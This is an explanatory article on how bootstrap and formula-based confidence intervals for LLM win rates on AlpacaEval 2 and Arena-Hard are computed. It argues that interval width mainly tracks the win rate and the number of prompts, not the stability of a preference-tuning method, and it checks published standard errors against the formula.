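# Bootstrap confidence intervals on LLM win rates, and whether a narrow interval shows a stable preference-tuning method

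## How win rates and bootstrap confidence intervals are computed

A win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers a language model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model, with a tie counting as half. Researchers use win rates to evaluate chat models on open-ended requests, which have no answer key, and above all to compare preference-tuning methods, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A test set holds only a few hundred prompts, so many papers report a standard error or a 95% confidence interval with each rate. The interval often comes from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data many times. Whether a narrow interval also shows that the tuning method is stable, as some readers infer, depends on which sources of variation the interval reflects.

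### Preference tuning

Preference tuning usually comes after a stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model on them and then apply reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without both and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, write its loss for one pair as

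$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ is the better answer and $y_-$ is the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of $\pi_\theta$ from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when training raises the better answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the worse answer's.

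SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, drops the frozen copy. It trains the model to give the better answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer, by a set margin. It is still a common baseline, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compares against it as one of the strongest DPO variants. When Qu and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B with each method, the DPO model had a win rate of 17.7% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and the SimPO model 19.2%. Their table gives no standard errors. A confidence interval would help show whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

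### From two answers to a win rate

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Xuechen Li, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In one example from its documentation, the prompt is "How did US states get their names?", the tested model is GPT-4, and the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline answers each prompt once, and that stored answer is reused for every tested model. The software puts both answers into a template under neutral labels and in random order, because judges tend to favour the first answer. A language model acting as the judge then picks the better one. Here it picked the baseline's, explaining that it was more detailed and had bold headings and more examples. The software matches the labels back to the models and records a score of 0 for GPT-4 on this prompt. A win would have scored 1, and two identical answers half a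 point each.

The win rate is the average of these scores over all $n$ prompts:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the same convention and adds half the tie rate to the share of wins.

Each comparison uses a single answer from each model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, sampled the tested models' AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, so sampling again from the same prompt would have produced a different answer and perhaps a different verdict.

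A language model does the judging mainly because people are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval's developers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 prompts and found that their 2023 GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 69.2% of the time. A single human annotator matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, at roughly twenty times the price. When two answers clearly differed in length, the GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, compared with 64% for the humans. The developers thought the humans' preference for longer answers might reflect a limitation of the annotation set-up more than a true bias. They later changed how they computed the win rate because of the judge's preference for longer answers.

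### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and originally used GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) as both the baseline and the judge. The judge outputs a single token, and the software reads the probability the judge assigned to each label, so the score for a prompt can be 0.8 or 0.35 instead of just 1 or 0. The raw win rate is the average of the 805 scores.

Raw rates turned out to be easy to inflate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against itself by definition, and only changed its instructions. Told to be concise, it fell to 22.9%; told to give as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

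$$\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\,\text{length}}{\text{s.d. of } \Delta\,\text{length}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term captures the difference in length between the two answers, and the tanh flattens it because extra length matters less and less. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and the $\psi$ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. After fitting, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The same changes of instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled rate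 only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Papers now usually report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates.

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user queries into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score them for qualities such as specificity and complexity. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, 500 in all. Each tested model is compared with an older baseline model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and then picks one of five labels, which run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It judges every prompt twice, swapping the positions of the answers, so each tested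 model receives 1,000 verdicts. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 bootstrap rounds.

Both benchmarks lost their original judge in 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0314, and recommended gpt-5 or gpt-4.1 instead. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Deprecation notice*, confirms that gpt-4-1106-preview is no longer available. The baseline answers are stored text and can still be used, but a judge has to run again for every new model. Papers were already using different judges in February, when *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* still used gpt-4-1106-preview and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks to save money. AlpacaEval remains at version 2. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts are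 version 0.1, and there is now a version 2.0, which, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

Win rates from different judges should not be compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the 2024 post that introduced Arena-Hard, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet had a win rate of 46.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 63.6% with Claude 3 Opus as judge, on the same prompts and against the same baseline.

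### The standard error and two intervals by formula

Suppose that every verdict is a plain win or loss and that the $n$ prompts are independent draws from a large population of possible prompts. If the model's true win rate over that population is $p$, the score on one prompt has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the estimated standard deviation of the win rate over repeated draws of test prompts, is the square root of this, with the observed rate in place of the unknown one:

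$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 50% this comes to 1.8 percentage points for 805 prompts and 2.2 for 500.

AlpacaEval's software computes the standard error slightly differently, dividing the standard deviation of the actual scores, calculated with $n-1$ in the denominator, by $\sqrt n$. When every verdict is a win or a loss, this agrees with the formula. On the first version of the benchmark, Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023, had a win rate of 70.4% with a published standard error of 1.6 points, and the formula applied to the published rate gives 1.61 (own calculation). When there are ties, or when the scores are probabilities as in AlpacaEval 2, the scores vary less than zeros and ones do, so the formula gives a standard error that is somewhat too large.

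The simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, is $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. It uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A model that wins half of 805 prompts gets an interval from 46.5% to 53.5%, which is 6.9 percentage points wide.

Close to 0% or 100% the Wald interval breaks down. With one win in 20 prompts it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and with no wins at all it shrinks to a single point at zero, as if 20 losses had settled the matter. Edwin Wilson proposed a better construction in 1927. Instead of computing one standard error from the observed rate, it tries out every candidate value $p_0$ for the true rate, works out the standard error that $p_0$ would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with $z = 1.96$,

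$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6% for one win in 20 and 0% to 16.1% for no wins in 20. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a software framework for large evaluations, uses it for proportions because of how it behaves near 0% and 100%. The choice hardly matters in the middle of the range. For a 50% win rate on 805 prompts, the ends of the two intervals differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

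### The percentile bootstrap

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. Ideally one would measure the same model on thousands of fresh test sets and look at how much the win rate moves. Only one test set exists, so the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the whole population of prompts and draws new test sets from it. For a win rate the steps of the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, are these:

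1. List the score of each of the $n$ prompts.
2. Draw $n$ prompts from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Compute the win rate of the redrawn set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The number of repetitions is $B$; Mitra uses 1,000.
5. Sort the $B$ win rates and read off the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile. They are the ends of the 95% interval.

The resampling unit is the item that step 2 redraws, which here is the prompt. Arena-Hard's own procedure redraws comparisons instead, which affects the interval's width. Neither the tested model nor the judge has to run again, so a thousand repetitions take a moment on a laptop.

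Suppose a model has 9 wins, 2 ties and 9 losses on a test set of 20 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (9 + 1)/20, or 50%. Prompts 1 to 9 are the wins, 10 and 11 are the ties, and 12 to 20 are the losses. A first redraw might pick prompts 14, 3, 8, 17, 3, 11, 20, 5, 9, 14, 1, 17, 8, 12, 3, 6, 17, 9, 13 and 2. Prompts 3 and 17 appear three times each, and seven prompts, including 4 and 10, do not appear, which is about the usual number. The redrawn set has 11 wins, 1 tie and 8 losses, a win rate of 57.5%. Two more redraws might go as follows.

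| Set of 20 prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 2 | 9 | 50.0% |
| Redraw 1 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 57.5% |
| Redraw 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 42.5% |
| Redraw 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47.5% |

After many thousands of redraws, the 2.5th percentile settles at 30% and the 97.5th at 70%. Both endpoints are round numbers because, with 20 prompts and half points for ties, the win rate can only change in steps of 2.5 points. The Wilson formula gives almost the same interval, 29.9% to 70.1%, and the Wald formula gives a slightly wider one, 28.1% to 71.9%.

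The small disagreement with Wald comes mostly from the ties. The standard deviation of the redrawn win rates is 10.6 points, while $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20}$ is 11.2. Ties lower the variance of a single score from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p) - t/4$, where $t$ is the share of ties. Here the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.225, and $\sqrt{0.225/20}$ is 10.6 points, the same as the bootstrap result. So for a plain average of scores, the bootstrap adds no information to a correct formula. With several hundred prompts and a win rate away from the extremes, the bootstrap interval and the interval from the corrected formula match apart from simulation noise.

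The bootstrap is more useful where no short formula exists. For example, the length-controlled win rate comes from a fitted regression, so one can redraw the prompts, refit the regression, and record the new rate each time. Mitra warns that the percentile method can be biased with small samples and skewed measures, and offers a corrected version (the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap) that shifts the two percentiles. The number of redraws also matters, because with only 100, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results.

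### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena-Hard's scores pass through one more step, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor $i$ a strength $a_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(a_i - a_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - a_j)}}$$

The DPO loss is based on the same equation, with two answers in place of two competitors. On Chatbot Arena, different language models face different opponents, so a raw share of wins would overrate those that happened to face weak ones. Fitting the strengths by logistic regression corrects for this. Li and colleagues adopted the method from Chatbot Arena, fitting the strengths to all verdicts and then converting each one into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

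With one tested model and one baseline there is nothing to correct for. Only the difference in strength, $d$, enters the equation. If the model has $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons, with each tie adding half a win, the log-likelihood of the verdicts is

$$w \log \sigma(d) + (n - w)\log(1 - \sigma(d))$$

Its derivative is $w - n\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = w/n$, so the fitted win rate is the share of wins. In the example with 20 prompts, $w$ is 10, so $d$ is 0 and the fitted win rate is 50%, the same as from counting.

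Adding more models to the fit changes nothing as long as each is compared only with the baseline, because each model's difference in strength from the baseline appears only in the terms for its own comparisons. Arena-Hard has this design, so its ordinary score is a share of wins in which lopsided verdicts carry extra weight, and the baseline scores 50% with an interval of zero width. The fitted score no longer equals this weighted share once the regression includes other terms, as in the benchmark's "style control" option, which adjusts for answer length and formatting.

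### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the model's true win rate. Suppose someone repeated the evaluation a thousand times with the same model, judge and baseline, each time drawing 805 new prompts of the same kind and computing an interval. If the procedure works as intended, about 950 of the thousand intervals would contain the true win rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not, and a reader cannot tell which from the paper.

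Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value, and it can be well below the stated confidence level. Suppose a model's true win rate is 5% and the test set has 20 prompts. The model has a 36% chance of losing on all 20, in which case the Wald interval is the single point zero and misses the true rate. In rare cases the interval also misses by lying entirely above 5%, so the coverage of this 95% interval is only 64%.

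The true value is the win rate that this particular model would have, against this baseline and under this judge, if it answered every prompt in the population from which the test prompts came. For example, the model that Qu and colleagues tuned with DPO has a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and the Wald formula gives an interval of roughly 15.1% to 20.3% (own calculation from the published rate, and slightly too wide, because the scores are probabilities). This interval applies to one set of weights and reflects only the uncertainty from sampling 805 prompts. The weights came from one complete training run with its own random seed and settings. A second run with another seed would produce a different model with its own true win rate, and the bootstrap can't measure that variation because it only resamples the first model's scores.

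## The view that a narrow interval shows a stable tuning method

Several papers treat a smaller standard error, or a narrower interval, as evidence that a tuning method is stable. The reasoning is that people want a dependable chat model, which does about equally well on all requests, and a model with a high average can still fail on some. The standard error seems to measure this variation because it is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores on single prompts.

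Every model on AlpacaEval 2 answers the same prompts, so the number of prompts can't explain why one model has a smaller standard error than another. The model with the smaller standard error must have scores that vary less across prompts. If both models also started from the same weights and trained on the same data, they differ only in tuning method, so the method should be the reason for the lower variation.

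The algebra is correct. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what makes a model's scores scatter.

### Where the argument works best

Suppose a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and two models answer the same ten prompts.

| Model | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 6.6 to 7.4 |
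| B | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 7.0 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 5.2 to 8.8 |

The averages are equal, but B's interval is about four and a half times as wide as A's. (Both intervals use 1.96 standard errors. With only ten prompts, a larger multiplier would be better, but it would widen both by the same factor.) Someone choosing a model for customer service would have good reason to prefer A, and picking the model with the narrower interval would lead to that choice.

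The example needs intermediate scores because two models that each win exactly half of their prompts and lose the rest have the same number of ones and zeros, and so the same standard deviation.

AlpacaEval 2 lies in between, because its ordinary win rate averages probabilities, unlike the "discrete" win rate that *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also reports. A model that scores 0.5 on every prompt and a model that scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest both have a win rate of 50%, but the standard error is 0 for the first and 1.8 points for the second. However, the probability reflects how sure the judge is that one answer beats the other, which is not the same as how good the answer is. The scores are also relative to the baseline, so a model that fails on exactly the prompts where the baseline fails can look equally good on every prompt.

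### Papers that read the interval this way

Li and Xu (2026) make the claim most directly in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, UIDPO, replaces SimPO's reward with one based on how predictable each token is. The new reward favours answers in which predictability varies widely across the text but changes smoothly from one token to the next. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, with both methods. On AlpacaEval 2 the standard error was 1.50 for UIDPO and 1.54 for SimPO, and they write that "a smaller standard error implies more stable performance".

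This is a small difference on which to base the argument. Multiplied by $\sqrt{805}$, the two standard errors correspond to standard deviations of 42.6 and 43.7 points per prompt (own calculation). The largest possible value is about 50, so neither model's results are close to even. The difference also disappeared when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with both standard errors at 1.75. If the tuning method made the results more even, the difference should persist under another judge. Li and Xu estimate the random error of training and evaluation at around ±2.5 points and therefore discount the gaps in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but they make no such allowance for the standard errors. The argument would be stronger on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 0 to 10, but they report only the averages for that benchmark, 7.5 for UIDPO and 7.3 for SimPO.

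On Arena-Hard, UIDPO's win rate was 62.7%, with an interval from 1.9 points below to 1.7 points above. SimPO's was 66.6%, with an interval from 2.0 points below to 1.8 points above. If Li and Xu kept the benchmark's usual 100 bootstrap rounds, rerunning the bootstrap would move each end by about a quarter of a point by chance (own calculation), which is more than the 0.1-point difference between the two methods at each end. Li and Xu don't take this interval as a sign of stability. They write that it measures how similar a model's responses are to the baseline's and is "not directly related to performance".

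This view has some merit. A model that repeated the baseline's answers word for word would tie on every prompt, and its interval would have zero width. But the interval would also have zero width for a model that lost every prompt by the same margin, and that model would hardly resemble the baseline. The two readings are also hard to reconcile. The AlpacaEval 2 standard error and the Arena-Hard interval both estimate how much a win rate would change with new test prompts, so if one shows stability, the other should too.

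Li and Xu again use the standard error to choose between two versions of their reward. The Llama model tuned with the older version, which rewards uniformity over the whole text as well as locally, had a standard error of 11.4, compared with 1.75 for the model tuned with the new version. They infer that the older reward made quality vary severely from response to response, and call the new version "more stable". But the standard error of 805 scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 1.8 points, so the 11.4 must come from far fewer prompts or from a mistake.

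*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* extends this reading to several methods. Its own method, MixDPO, applies the DPO loss to pairs with a clear difference in quality and trains the model to imitate the better answer in the remaining pairs. The appendix gives standard errors from AlpacaEval 2 and says they "reflect the stability of each preference optimization objective" under that benchmark's procedure. The table below shows some of them for two base models released before 2025. SFT is the model before preference tuning, and KTO and SelectiveDPO are other tuning methods.

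| Method | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Standard error | Mistral 7B: win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.57% | 1.04 | 1.24% | 0.39 |
| KTO | 3.98% | 0.69 | 3.23% | 0.62 |
| SimPO | 13.17% | 1.19 | 5.47% | 0.80 |
| DPO | 16.77% | 1.32 | 4.72% | 0.75 |
| SelectiveDPO | 30.43% | 1.76 | 3.73% | 0.67 |
| MixDPO | 36.65% | 0.92 | 6.71% | 0.88 |

On Llama, MixDPO has the highest win rate and a smaller standard error than DPO or SimPO, though its value of 0.92 is about half of what the formula gives for that win rate. On Mistral, MixDPO has the largest standard error of all the methods, and the model without preference tuning, which loses almost every comparison, has the smallest. If a small standard error showed stability, MixDPO would be among the most stable methods on Llama and the least stable on Mistral.

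*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) draws a similar inference from human verdicts. In a blind survey of 107 people, its method COALA had a win rate of 39.1% on one dataset, with a Wald interval of ±9.2 points. The appendix presents such intervals as "mathematical evidence" for performance that is "stable and monotonically increasing". This interval is very wide, at 18.4 points, so the inference does not depend on the interval being narrow. A single interval also cannot show that performance is "monotonically increasing", because that requires a series of measurements.

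Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, also use a measure of spread to check for instability, but theirs is the standard deviation over three independent trials. Their system, TUSA, does not change the language model's weights. A small supervisor model steers the text as it is generated, and only at tokens where the supervisor is confident. The trials test whether this selective steering causes "unstable performance fluctuations". On 199 safety prompts, for example, TUSA beat a method that checks every token by a margin of 15.6 points (wins minus losses, as a share of all prompts). The standard deviation was 0.1, which describes how far the margin moves when the same system runs again. The standard error over prompts, which estimates how far the margin would move with a fresh set of prompts, is 4.7 points (own calculation from 61 wins, 108 ties and 30 losses).

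### Interval width as a measure of a judge's consistency

The same reasoning appears in research on judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure a judge's consistency without asking people for the correct verdicts. They took 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. They then computed the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a coherent ranking of the six answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges, changed its preference on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different strength, and on 25% when a single model had written all six.

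Feng and colleagues then compared these results with interval widths on Arena-Hard. They had each judge evaluate a standard set of models against a fixed baseline, bootstrapped the verdicts to get a 95% interval for each model, and averaged the widths. They write that a smaller average indicates that the judge is "more stable and reliable". The average widths had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the order test and 0.60 with the ranking test, so judges that contradicted themselves more often tended to produce wider intervals.

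Narrow intervals are a good sign only among judges that also respond to quality. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would give every model one win and one loss per prompt. All win rates would be 50%, and because this bootstrap redraws single verdicts, the intervals would be about as wide as they can get. A judge with firm preferences moves win rates away from 50%, which narrows the intervals. But a judge that always picked the baseline would be useless, and its intervals would have zero width.

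This use of interval width has one advantage over its use for tuning methods. The models and prompts stay the same, so differences in width at least come from the judge. These differences also show that a tuned model's interval depends partly on the judge. Li and Xu's standard errors showed the same dependence when the judge changed.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Some of the disagreement is about what "stable" means. In these papers, it can mean that performance is even across prompts, repeatable across training runs, insensitive to settings, or precisely measured. Inferring each of these from interval width requires different assumptions.

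Li and Xu have evenness across prompts in mind when they compare UIDPO with SimPO. There are more direct ways to examine it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) plots the distribution of win rates on single prompts, pooled over several opponents, which shows the share of prompts on which a model does badly. On randomly chosen prompts, training methods that guard against bad outcomes looked much like similar methods that don't. On the 100 most severe unsafe prompts, the methods without this protection had more prompts with low win rates. A standard error reduces such a distribution to one number, which would track evenness only if the judge graded answer quality on a scale with several steps and the models had the same prompts, the same judge and nearly the same average.

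Measuring repeatability across training runs requires more than one run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with five random seeds per method and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.6 points for ORPO, 2.3 for DPO and 3.3 for FocalPO. An interval built from such runs does show repeatability, as long as every method gets the same number of runs, because adding runs narrows the interval. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats the use of reasoning strategies and involves no training, the median width of the bootstrap intervals fell from about 5 points with 3 runs to 1.7 with 30 for the same strategies.

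A bootstrap interval over prompts from a single run could indicate how much a method varies between training runs only if methods whose scores vary more across prompts also vary more between runs. Checking that requires repeated training runs. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports such intervals for its own results and states that they "do not estimate variation across training runs".

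Li and Xu also write of "stability in parameters", because the same value of their mixing weight $\alpha$, 0.25, gave the best length-controlled win rate on both of their base models. Their results show that the standard error does not measure this kind of stability. On Llama 3 8B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.375 to 0.5 cut the length-controlled win rate from 62.3% to 41.0%, while the standard error fell slightly, from 1.75 to 1.66. An interval can show insensitivity to settings only if it reflects the spread across settings. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports the two kinds of spread separately. Its error bars for win rates against GPT-4 treat each prompt as an independent sample, while one figure gives the standard deviation across different reference models.

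Even the spread of results across hyperparameter settings on one benchmark may not hold on another. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares how four chat evaluations rank the same DPO configurations. For 8-billion-parameter models, the average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.32 with AlpacaEval 2 included and 0.92 without it.

The width of a confidence interval shows how precisely the win rate was measured, as long as the interval's coverage is close to the stated 95%. If COALA's developers had surveyed 428 people instead of 107 and found the same win rate, the interval would have been half as wide, with no change to the model.

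## The view that interval width reflects the win rate and the test set

The statistical objection to reading a narrow interval as a sign of stability is that the tuning method has very little effect on the standard error beyond its effect on the win rate. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the win rate determines how much the scores vary, so two models with the same win rate on the same number of prompts have the same standard error, however they were trained. On this view, a narrow interval points to a win rate far from 50%, a large test set, or a scoring rule that allows ties and fractional scores.

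### The formula and its ceiling

Let $w$ be the share of wins and $t$ the share of ties, so that the win rate is $p = w + t/2$. To get the variance of a single score $s$, start with the average of the squared scores. A win adds 1 to it, a tie adds ¼ and a loss adds nothing, so the average square is $w + t/4$, which equals $p - t/4$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

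$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \left(p - \frac{t}{4}\right) - p^2 = p(1-p) - \frac{t}{4}$$

Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error. Without ties, only $p$ and $n$ enter it.

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at a win rate of 50%, where it is ¼. With 805 prompts, the standard error therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/805}$, or 1.76 percentage points. The same limit applies to fractional scores, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average squared score cannot exceed $p$ and the variance cannot exceed $p(1-p)$.

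The next table gives the standard error and the width of the Wald interval for 805 prompts without ties (own calculation).

| Win rate | Standard error | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 1.62 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 1.73 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 1.76 | 6.9 |

A method that raises a model's win rate from 10% to 30% widens the interval by half. Above 50%, further improvement narrows the interval. Between 40% and 60%, the standard error hardly changes, so models in that range almost automatically look equally "stable".

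### Recomputing published standard errors

The formula is easy to check against papers in which standard errors are taken as a measure of stability. Li and Xu varied the settings of their method UIDPO on two older models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the answers to AlpacaEval 2's prompts. Their ablation tables cover 32 different models. Here are eight of them, with the standard error calculated from the win rate alone (own calculation, with $n-1$ in the denominator as in AlpacaEval's software).

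| Model | Win rate | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UIDPO, α = 0.25 | 56.2% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Llama, no preference tuning | 43.7% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Llama, UIDPO, α = 0.5 | 33.6% | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Mistral, UIDPO, α = 0.25 | 23.2% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Mistral, no preference tuning | 13.42% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Mistral, UIDPO, α = 1 | 4.66% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama, UIDPO, α = 0 | 52.7% | 1.76 | 1.92 |
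| Llama, older reward, α = 0.25 | 25.0% | 1.53 | 11.4 |

The formula matches 28 of the 32 published values to the last printed digit and is off by 0.01 on two more. It uses no information about the reward, the settings or the base model. It also accounts for the tie between UIDPO and SimPO under this judge, since their win rates were 56.2% and 56.1% and the formula gives 1.75 for both.

The last two rows of the table exceed the ceiling. A standard error of 1.92 at a win rate of 52.7% would fit about 680 scored prompts, which would mean some 130 verdicts were missing. The standard error of 11.4, which Li and Xu read as instability, would fit about 15 scored prompts. For example, three wins, one tie and ten losses give a win rate of 25.0% and a standard error of 11.4. A misprint is just as possible. Either way, the figure comes from the evaluation or a typesetting error, and the older reward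 may well have produced answers no more uneven than the rest.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* presents standard errors as a reflection of stability, and those in its appendix table match the formula even more closely. Of the 16 entries, 14 agree with the formula to all four printed decimal places when each win rate is converted into a whole number of wins out of 805 (own calculation). For instance, the Llama model tuned with DPO has a win rate of 16.77%, which is 135 wins, and the formula and the table both give a standard error of 1.3176. Agreement this close also means that these 14 evaluations had practically no ties or fractional scores.

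The two exceptions are MixDPO and SelectiveDPO, both on Llama. At MixDPO's win rate of 36.65%, the standard error should be about 1.70, but the published value is 0.9206. Ties could lower it that far only if they made up about two thirds of all verdicts, leaving roughly 4% wins and 31% losses. That is hard to believe, because the same judge gave the other models no ties. SelectiveDPO has a published standard error of 1.7630 at a win rate of 30.43%, but the maximum possible at that win rate with 805 prompts is 1.62.

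Both odd standard errors would be normal for a different win rate. A model with 59 wins and one tie has a win rate of 7.4% and a standard error of exactly 0.9206, while a standard error of 1.7630 corresponds to a win rate of about 49% or 51%. The most likely explanation is that someone copied them from other evaluations. The paper's main results and appendix also give different win rates for three of the 16 models, so the paper seems to mix results from more than one evaluation. MixDPO's apparent combination of a high win rate and a small standard error is therefore probably an error in the table.

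### The Arena-Hard intervals from 2024

Much of the later literature takes its intervals from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). Meng and colleagues tuned four models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families with nine methods each, and they evaluated 40 models in total, including the four before preference tuning. For each, they report a standard error on AlpacaEval 2, labeled "standard deviation", and a 95% interval on Arena-Hard. They write that these figures "do not exhibit any significant outliers or instability". In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) reprinted the intervals for the Mistral base model and added one for their own method, BPO, which generalizes the DPO loss.

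| Mistral 7B base model | Win rate | 95% interval | Width | Width expected from the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (no preference tuning) | 1.3% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| DPO | 10.4% | 9.4 to 11.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| SimPO | 16.6% | 15.1 to 18.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| BPO | 16.9% | 15.3 to 18.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The SFT model has the narrowest interval because it loses nearly every comparison. If interval width measured stability, preference tuning would make this model less stable, and the method with the best win rate would be the least stable. The pattern extends beyond this base model. In all four of Meng and colleagues' groups, the model without preference tuning has the lowest win rate, and in three of them it has the narrowest interval or ties for it.

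The last column comes from a line fitted to all 40 models, which gives a width of 8.9 points times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ (own calculation). The multiplier depends on the unit that Arena-Hard's bootstrap resamples, but the pattern across models does not. The correlation between published width and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.94.

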